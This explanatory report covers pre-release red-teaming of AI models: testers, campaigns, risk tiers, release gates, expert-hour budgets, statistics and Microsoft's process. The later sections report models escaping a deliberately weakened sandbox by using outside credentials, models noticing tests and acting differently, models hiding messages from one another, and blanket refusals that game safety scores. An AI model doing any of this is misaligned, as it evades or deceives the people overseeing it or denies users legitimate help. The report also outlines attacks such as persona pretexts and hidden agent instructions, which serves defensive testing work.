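# Expert Red-Teaming Before AI Model Releases: How Risk Levels Decide Who Tests and How Often

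## What expert red-teaming is, who does it and what a release gate is

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can find faults before other people do. Before a major release, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people to do this by hand. Some of these testers are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a particular harm rather than of AI. For example, a virologist might try to get the system to give instructions for growing a pathogen. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) names the charity Thorn as a partner on child safety and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue as a partner on elections.

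*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American analysts at the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems. OpenAI has used outside testers on its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

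*AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term "red-teaming" for evaluation by third parties and treats it as a branch of ordinary software testing. Developers also use the term for tests by their own staff. They distinguish manual red-teaming, in which people write the inputs and judge the outputs, from automated red-teaming, in which software does both. The developers' broader definition is more practical here because much of the argument over who should test is about when a developer's own staff or software are enough.

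### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it is useful mainly because a developer can run two models through it and compare their scores. A red team has no fixed list of tests, so its members can adapt to the system and search for its worst behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes this as the method's key advantage. However, the results are hard to reproduce because they depend on who is on the team, what instructions they had, how many rounds of attack they made and which tools the model could use. A red team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or poor access.

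An uplift study measures how access to an AI system affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system and compare how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out this design in detail. It also criticizes the lack of a settled meaning for "uplift", which OpenAI has used for gains between model versions rather than gains by people. Red-teaming might show that a virologist can get a chatbot to write out a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus, but the transcript wouldn't show whether a novice with that protocol would get further than a novice with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current practice because exercises stop once the harmful text appears, and reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with conventional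 tools.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

A model may be able to write a working cyberattack but refuse almost everyone who asks for one. Testers therefore need different set-ups to find out whether the model can write the attack and whether it will.

A capability test checks whether a model has the ability at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a dangerous capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could enable severe harm and so needs costly protections. Refusals interfere with such a test, so testers may use a version of the model that rarely or never refuses. In a safeguard test, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them. Safeguards here are any measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account.

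OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much the results of capability tests and safeguard tests can differ. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found in capability tests that the model could discover unknown vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile code. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use inputs designed to get a model past its refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, and because OpenAI chose the test set, the figure doesn't show how often ordinary misuse would succeed.

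Once a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it rests on its safeguards, which is why *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls them potentially "load bearing". *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, recommends that developers state what each safeguard must prevent, gather evidence that it does so, partly through third parties, and reassess regularly, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends judging the safeguards separately for each major deployment, since a model can have different protections on different platforms.

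### A campaign, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises a campaign, the paper's term for a test effort with a defined scope. The white paper is about method rather than the company's rules on which models need outside experts.

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, a structured account of who might use the system to do what harm to whom. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. They write questions for each area. In the natural sciences, for instance, they ask whether the model changes how fast, accurate or expensive risky work is, or how much expertise it takes. Outside testers can refine the questions or add areas that the staff missed.

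The threat model determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and biased depictions mattered more, so it made sense to recruit a different group. Breaking a model also takes different skills from knowing a subject. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier studies by participant, with separate categories for domain experts, expert red-teamers and crowdworkers. A toxicologist can recognise a dangerous answer but may not know how to get past a refusal, which is a reason to include both domain experts and expert red-teamers on a team.

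The next choice is which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved states, and testers may see a different one from the one released to the public. Early access to a model without safeguards can reveal new abilities in time to influence later training. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a model is harder to use, may not show everything it could do, and does not show how safe the final product will be. A later version with refusals and filters is closer to that product. Only the released product has all the protections, including action against abusive accounts, and by then the public is already using it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a shorter summary of the same work, notes that testers may get several versions during a campaign.

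The testers then receive instructions and access to the model. To discover unfamiliar risks, OpenAI leaves the instructions open and lets testers explore, but when it wants to check a known risk, it specifies the threat and the form of the answer. Testing through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, allows thousands of systematic attempts, while testing the ordinary consumer product shows what a user would encounter.

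Each tester files findings in a set format: the prompt and the response (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a severity rating, and notes explaining that rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. When no policy covers an example, the company must either write one or change how it wants the model to behave.

Developers use what testers find to fix their systems. Testers of an early DALL-E system found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a protection against this and a test that detects any departure from the preset voices.

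Fixes need to be retested, a step the white paper covers only briefly. Majumdar and colleagues say more bluntly that an organisation is putting on a performance if it doesn't track the faults, repair them and verify that the repairs caused no new ones.

The last step turns findings into tests that software can repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones the testers had written. A language model in DALL-E 3 writes the request that goes to the image generator, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it acceptably. Anthropic describes the same progression, from an expert's improvised probing to hundreds or thousands of machine-made variations. OpenAI still reuses earlier findings. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports the model's release tests, describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier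 testing periods to make sure they no longer work.

These repeat tests cost little and let a developer check many later versions for a problem that one expert found, but they only cover what somebody has already thought of. Automated attackers can generate new attempts, but as of 2024 OpenAI found that they tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that failed, and was working on training methods to fix this. Manual campaigns still take a lot of money and staff time, so developers have to choose where to use them. The white paper adds that as models get better at advanced science, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

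### Who does the testing

Five kinds of people or bodies may examine a system before its release, and they don't all examine the same thing.

| Who | What they know best | Usual access | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | How the system works and what it is for | Full | Wants the product to ship |
| Internal red team | Attack methods and the company's past failures | Broad | Did not build the product, but has the same employer |
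| External evaluator | A field of harm, or specialist test methods | Whatever the developer grants | Outside the company, but may depend on it for fees or future access |
| Auditor | Standards, records and procedures | Documents and staff, sometimes systems | Outside the company, which often pays |
| Certifier | The legal requirements for a type of product | Technical files, sometimes the product | Answerable for its approval, though the applicant may pay |

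The people with the best access to a model also have the strongest reason to want testing to find no problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off on it early to meet the launch date. An internal red team is separate from the group that built the system, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

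External evaluators have the opposite problem, because they see the model but little of the company around it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, find that most of them work on checkpoints through an API, though some receive a "helpful-only" variant without the usual refusals. The developer also decides who gets access and on what terms, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes researchers who risk losing access or facing legal threats for probing a model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers may also have research or business interests of their own, which early access to a model can serve. The AI Security Institute notes that state bodies can bring national-security information that a company lacks.

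Auditing a company's compliance is different from testing its model. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements. An auditor could confirm, without ever prompting the model, that a company held every meeting and completed every test in its safety plan. If the plan called for a weak test, the company could pass the audit by carrying out that test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor was hired to do. They propose a broader audit that evaluates the systems as well as checking the company's claims.

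A certifier, by contrast, has a veto, because certain products cannot legally be sold without its formal approval. Such a body is called a notified body in EU law.

### Risk tiers, triggers and release gates

A risk tier is a level of possible harm for which an organisation or a law sets duties, such as testing by outside experts. Some developers define their tiers by capability thresholds, which are abilities that move a model into a higher tier with stricter duties. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

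A system's tier determines how much testing it gets the first time, and triggers determine when it must be tested again. A trigger can be an event, a measured change or an elapsed period, such as a new feature, a jump in a benchmark score or the passage of six months. Without triggers, a company can keep citing last year's test of a system it has changed many times since.

A release gate is the point at which a named person or body looks at the results and may approve, delay or refuse the release. The power to refuse distinguishes it from an advisory review, in which experts report their concerns but somebody else can still go ahead. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for chatbots that look up documents before answering, builds this distinction into software. Depending on a measurement's setting, a failure can block the release, send it to a person for review, or only appear in the report.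 Certain critical failures block the release whatever the setting, and missing evidence can never produce a pass. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) supports such absolute blocks because an average score can hide one intolerable result among ninety-nine good ones.

Software can enforce such a rule once somebody has written it, but harder judgements need a person with authority, and companies do not always make clear who that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks for its go/no-go procedure because the framework had a matrix for deployment decisions but did not explain who makes them. Even when a gate is well defined, the company that wants to release the product usually controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk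 is acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators eventually decide whether high-risk models can be released.

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain wants to release a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chain's rules set three tiers of testing. The development team runs only automated tests on a chatbot that gives opening hours, and the internal red team spends two days testing one that recommends shampoo. The medicines chatbot belongs in the top tier, which covers any system that could affect what a patient takes. Outside pharmacists and toxicologists must attack it by hand, and the chief safety officer must approve its release.

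The medicines chatbot goes into the top tier. On the third day, a toxicologist finds that it refuses to discuss overdoses with the public but will tell anyone who claims to be a nurse which quantities are lethal. The safety officer refuses the release. The developers change the safeguard, and the toxicologist tests it again, posing as a nurse, a vet and a worried parent. The officer then approves the release, and the toxicologist's prompts go into the automated test set.

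The rules also list what triggers another expert test: a new kind of input, a failure rate above 1% on the automated tests, or twelve months since the last expert test. When the team rewrites the chatbot's greeting, none of these applies, so the automated tests are enough. In the spring, the team lets customers send photographs of their prescriptions. Because photographs are a new kind of input, two pharmacists return to test only how the chatbot reads them. The release decision then goes back to the safety officer.

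If the safety officer only advised the head of product instead of approving the release, the toxicologist would do the same work and find the same fault. But the head of product, who has already put the launch date on posters in four hundred shops, could read the memo and release the chatbot anyway.

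## Why a full manual test cannot be repeated on every version

The pharmacy chain's chatbot did one job, so a few pharmacists and toxicologists could test it by hand within days. A general-purpose model answers questions about virology, network security, elections and self-harm, and its developer may replace it within three months. Testing every version by hand in every field would require more specialists than the developer can easily recruit and more time than its release schedule allows.

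### The supply of expert hours

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that organisations with less money than OpenAI can run manual red-teaming campaigns at scale. The cost rises further as models improve, because testers need more hours per finding to break stronger safeguards.

Developers seldom publish those hours, but they can be estimated for a biology exercise described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare earths. The exercise, which covered one field and one model, took 512 hours of work if everyone used the full time.

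Graders then had to assess the reports, and they estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce them, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. To give a score that low, a grader has to understand three weeks of specialist work and see why it would fail in practice. Probably fewer people can do that than can take part.

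A developer can't always solve this by hiring more widely, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. A weapons physicist might recognise a correct answer about a nuclear device but be legally barred from confirming it to the company. The findings are sensitive too. Ahmad and colleagues warn of information hazards, meaning knowledge that helps people do harm once it spreads, such as a jailbreak that few people know about yet. They recommend strict control over who sees such material, which makes it hard to use public competitions, an otherwise cheap way to get many testers.

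The work can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues say this can lower their productivity or cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. A child-safety specialist contracted for forty hours a week may therefore be unable to spend all forty on the worst material. Their white paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

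### Several configurations and frequent releases

Developers often release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

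Even a test of the public version involves more than one model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A virologist testing what the public can get out of Fable therefore has to test Fable, its filter and Opus 5.

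The filters also change between versions. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That may be true, since the old filters also blocked harmless requests, but an expert's failure to get past the old filters in September doesn't show whether that expert could get past the looser filters introduced in November.

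New versions can arrive less than three months apart. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first pair of models on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November, after another 69 days. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

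Outside testers get only a small part of that time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Press reports had already described shortened tests at OpenAI in 2025.

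Twenty business days would fit into the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but only if the testers had something close to the finished model four weeks before release. Developers can offer an earlier checkpoint instead, but it may differ from the final model. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz notes that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference made the test more cautious, but a checkpoint could just as easily be weaker than the final model.

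Findings also go out of date after release. Ahmad and colleagues point out that companies often change models and products already in use, so a risk that testers found may disappear, or one they thought minor may grow.

### An illustrative budget

In a hypothetical example, a developer assigns ten experts to each of six domains. Each expert spends 40 hours testing the model with safeguards and 40 hours testing it without them. A full test of one version takes 6 × 10 × 40 × 2 = 4,800 hours.

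If the developer releases twelve versions a year and fully tests each one, the experts work 57,600 hours, or 32 working years of 1,800 hours each. The developer could instead fully test two versions, test four in a single domain, and run only automated checks on the other six.

| Test | Versions a year | Expert hours per version | Expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, all six domains | 2 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
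| One domain, both configurations | 4 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Automated checks only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | | 12,800 |

The rationed plan takes about seven working years, or 22% of the hours needed to fully test every version. Full testing would require each of the sixty experts to work 960 hours a year for the developer, more than half of a full-time job. Few practising virologists could accept that, and those who did would have less time for the laboratory work that made them useful as testers. Under the rationed plan, each expert would work 160 hours a year on the two full tests, plus 80 hours for each single-domain test in their own field. Microsoft has said that fully manual testing became impractical for the company.

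The budget excludes grading, maintaining the automated checks and retesting. If each full test found a fault in one domain and the same ten experts had to repeat their work after the fix, the total would rise by 1,600 hours to 14,400, or eight working years.

The saving carries a risk, because no expert looks at six of the twelve versions. If one of those six gains an ability that the automated checks don't cover, the developer may not find out until the next expert test. By then, the public could have been using that version for months.

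### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers try 2,000 times to make the model fail and never succeed. If the attempts were independent random trials, the testers could use statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often the model could still fail.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal 0.05. When p is small, this value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n trials would be clean less than one time in twenty.

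After 2,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. A service that received a million similar requests a day could fail 1,500 times a day and still be consistent with the test results. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, those would take 25,000 hours, almost twice the yearly total in the rationed budget.

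Even this modest guarantee doesn't apply to red-teaming, because the attempts are neither random nor independent. Red-teamers choose requests that they think will cause trouble, rather than a random sample of those the model will receive, so their failure rate is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. It may also be lower than the rate for an attacker who has months to work and a method that nobody on the team thought of.

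Testers also learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so 2,000 prompts might be variations on only twenty ideas. If all the variations on an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to twenty trials than to 2,000, and the rule gives a bound of 15% instead of 0.15%. That bound would apply only to the kinds of ideas this team has, and nobody knows how those compare with an attacker's.

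A failure rate is an odd measure of safety against attackers because they don't pick their prompts at random. Once somebody posts a working prompt online, thousands of people can use it until the developer blocks it, so a jailbreak that only one attempt in a million would discover can then work almost every time.

Anthropic reported in its card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The value of that result depends on who searched and for how long. After a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended treating such results as a snapshot under particular conditions. But people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

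### A laboratory trial overtaken by new models

Uplift studies, unlike red-teaming, can use random assignment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with language models or with only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent adjudicators judged the results.

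The trial mainly measured how many people completed the core of the workflow. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with language models and five (6.6%) in the internet group, which is not a significant difference. The people with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

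The interval is consistent with anything from a one-quarter reduction in success to more than a doubling. Because few people in either group finished the workflow, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the main outcome. The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is even weaker evidence about the models people use now. Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is a company's judgement about risk, not a laboratory result, so it doesn't refute the trial. But nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and a developer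 can't cite a null result from 2025 as evidence that its current model is harmless.

The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 was faster, and its findings were available at release, but parts of it relied on opinion. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but people often misjudge how well they would have done without a tool they have just used. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a control group, but their study took months and described models that were already becoming outdated when it was published.

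### What automation can replace

Software can take over part of the work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares human and automated attacks on a public platform with thirty security challenges built around language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did better on most of the challenges and was strongest where the solution required systematic search or pattern matching, though people sometimes did better where a challenge required creative reasoning or a new approach.

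The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because users chose their own method. Only about one in twenty used automation, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. The challenges also had definite solutions, so software could check whether an attempt had succeeded. Checking whether a laboratory protocol written by a model would work is harder to automate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such success rates are hard to compare. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the human average. Automated methods may make many times more attempts than a person would. For example, suppose a program succeeds ten times in 1,000 attempts and a person succeeds once in five. The program's success rate is 1% and the person's is 20%, but the program has found up to ten faults, perhaps in an afternoon. A developer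 deciding how to divide its budget would learn more from the number of distinct faults each method found and the cost of finding each one.

Automation is better than manual testing for running the same test on many versions. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, too many for a human team to repeat on each new model. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, a drop too large to be due to chance.

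Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test, 0.2 percentage points worse than Mythos 5.2. That difference is too small to show which model behaves better, because each score would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way even if the scenarios were independent.

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 13 November 2026) describes the weaknesses of such tests. It covers safety tests in general, most of which are automated, and defines them as measures of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests, so the claim is unsupported if those tests measure the wrong thing.

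Refusal rates are the paper's main example. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's argument that a model could refuse every question about suicide, score well and still fail people who need help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also recommends that subject specialists help design the test, because they know which situations are realistic and what a good answer would be. A psychologist should help write an automated suicide-prevention test, but does not need to be present each time it runs.

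Single-prompt tests also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who is planning a romance scam. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless when read alone. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and the tested model fails if it gives even one inappropriate reply. This standard is much stricter, because a model that goes wrong on 1% of replies would pass 99% of single-prompt tests but, if its errors were independent, only about 90% of ten-reply conversations.

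At this scale, another model usually grades the conversations. According to Kumari, Anthropic acknowledges that such graders can miss harmful details and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. They may also pass an answer because it includes a warning, even when dangerous instructions come right after it. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, which takes expert time, though much less than reading every conversation.

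Automated tests are cheap and repeatable, but they can also be hazardous to run. Some turn off the usual safeguards to see how the model behaves without them, and a capable model may then act outside the test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models access to the internet.

Automated tests still depend on people to find new problems to test for. People who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI discovered that it could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests for whether one copy of a model could hide a message that another copy could read. Software could run those tests on every later model.

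Models that recognise tests are a problem for both human testers and automated tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. More trials don't help if the model behaves differently in all of them than it does in real use. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of the model's use inside the company and research into the model's internal workings.

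### Whether another team would find the same faults

There is little reason to expect two teams to find the same faults in a model, so a developer may not be able to rely on a single test. CSET describes red-teaming as highly subjective, and much depends on who is testing. People at its workshop generally agreed that red-teaming had no accepted best practices, and CSET could not identify a way to judge whether one system had been tested better than another.

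Automated tests are easier to repeat, but their results also depend on how the test is run. Anthropic warns that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or when a test uses open questions instead of multiple choice. It asks developers to publish their test settings and the uncertainty in their scores. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more when testers evaluate a full product instead of a model alone, and more still when several AI agents work together.

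Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because system cards often give few details about how testers got their results. CSET suggests two measurements that would make campaigns easier to compare. Testers could attack the model both with and without safeguards to show how much difference the safeguards make. They could also record the edit distance between successful prompts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into another. If a prompt that worked against the old version also works against the new one after three words are changed, the fix was probably superficial.

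A developer could also measure the disagreement directly by giving two teams the same model, instructions and hours. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with five faults on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 faults. The teams have found 30 different faults between them, so about 30 more remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. In the budget above, a second team for one full test would take another 4,800 hours.

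## Microsoft: a central red team for high-risk products, product teams for the rest

Microsoft puts AI into far more products than its specialist testers can examine, so most product teams have to test their own work. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Its central AI Red Team carried out a little over 100 test campaigns in 2025.

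Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, works independently of the product groups. At first it looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to attack older machine-learning systems, and it now also looks for harmful content, bias and bad advice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024. Of the products tested, 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

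### From registration to release

The team building a product answers a small set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply, so employees who know little about AI risk can still get a product into the right process. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's internal tool also screens for uses banned by EU law, such as social scoring. The product team then works out what could go wrong, using methods such as a written impact assessment.

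Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft's process for high-impact uses of AI. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Systems that decide who gets health care first or warn factory workers of danger would qualify. The reviewers can impose requirements beyond the company's usual ones. They handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, and nearly 30% of those involved systems built for particular customers.

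The product team tests the product with tools and guidance from the AI Red Team. *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft's guide for outside developers who build on its models, gives an idea of what this kind of testing involves. It recommends a mix of security testers, ordinary users who had no part in building the product, and subject experts, such as medical experts for a chatbot that helps health care providers.

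The guide recommends that testers first explore freely and list the harms they find, then use the list to direct later rounds. Automated measurement should start only after a round of manual testing, because until then the team doesn't know what to measure. The guide also warns against treating a few striking examples as evidence of how common a harm is.

Before release, experts from Microsoft's responsible AI staff review the results and may add requirements. The product often goes to a small group of users first.

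Microsoft's central and product teams divided the work on Copilot Cowork, for example, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars. Cowork needed a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on a user's behalf. The AI Red Team helped identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent, and Cowork's developers ran the evaluations. The developers also made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The company says the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no figures.

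For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records, the product team ran its own red-teaming exercises. It also had more than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public assess the product's safety, clarity and tone. Clinicians also helped design the automated tests, so the product got a lot of expert attention even though Microsoft doesn't mention the AI Red Team in its account.

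### Which products must go to the central team

In 2023, Microsoft committed to independent red-teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment. The independent testers could come from inside the company. That October, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it was setting up processes for its AI Red Team to test all generative AI products classed as high risk. It described the team as independent of the groups that build the models and products.

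Later reports describe the AI Red Team's work differently. The 2025 report assigns it the "highest risk" systems and models, and the 2026 report assigns it "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". Neither explains how Microsoft decides which products those are. The company may still send every high-risk product to the team, but these descriptions don't confirm it. The clearest statement of coverage is for 2024, when the team tested every model in Microsoft's Phi family of small language models and every flagship model added to the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

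A Sensitive Uses review doesn't seem to guarantee a central test. Microsoft had more than four Sensitive Uses cases for every red-team operation, using the 2025 figure for operations. Some operations cover several products, but the 80 that Bullwinkel and colleagues described covered only slightly more than 100 products. At that rate, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, including some models that weren't Sensitive Uses cases.

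The volume of reviews has also grown faster than the number of operations.

| | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI reviews | More than 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) | About 90% |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 (2024) | More than 100 (2025) | About 50% |
| Reviews per operation | About 19 | About 25 | |

The ratio of reviews to operations is rough because the latest figures cover different twelve-month periods. A rising ratio could be harmless if most of the extra reviews were for minor features. It would matter if high-risk products had also increased faster than the team's capacity, but Microsoft doesn't publish the number of operations by risk level.

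### Who can stop a release

The AI Red Team reports faults, but Microsoft's descriptions of the team don't mention any power to block a launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team is "tasked only with identifying risks", while product teams have the resources to fix them. In the pharmacy example, the toxicologist likewise found the fault, but the safety officer decided whether to release the chatbot.

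In one operation, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component. An attacker could upload a malicious video file and potentially reach the company's internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A test of the AI model alone would have missed this ordinary security flaw.

Before a release, the team that develops Phi trains the model, measures its behaviour, sends a candidate to the AI Red Team and uses the findings for more training, repeating this cycle several times. After several rounds on Phi-3, harmful content fell by 75% on average. Testers of a later version, Phi-4 Multimodal, found that it would guess sensitive facts about people from their voices, such as their personality or country of origin. It did so in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to make such guesses cut the figure to 0.4%.

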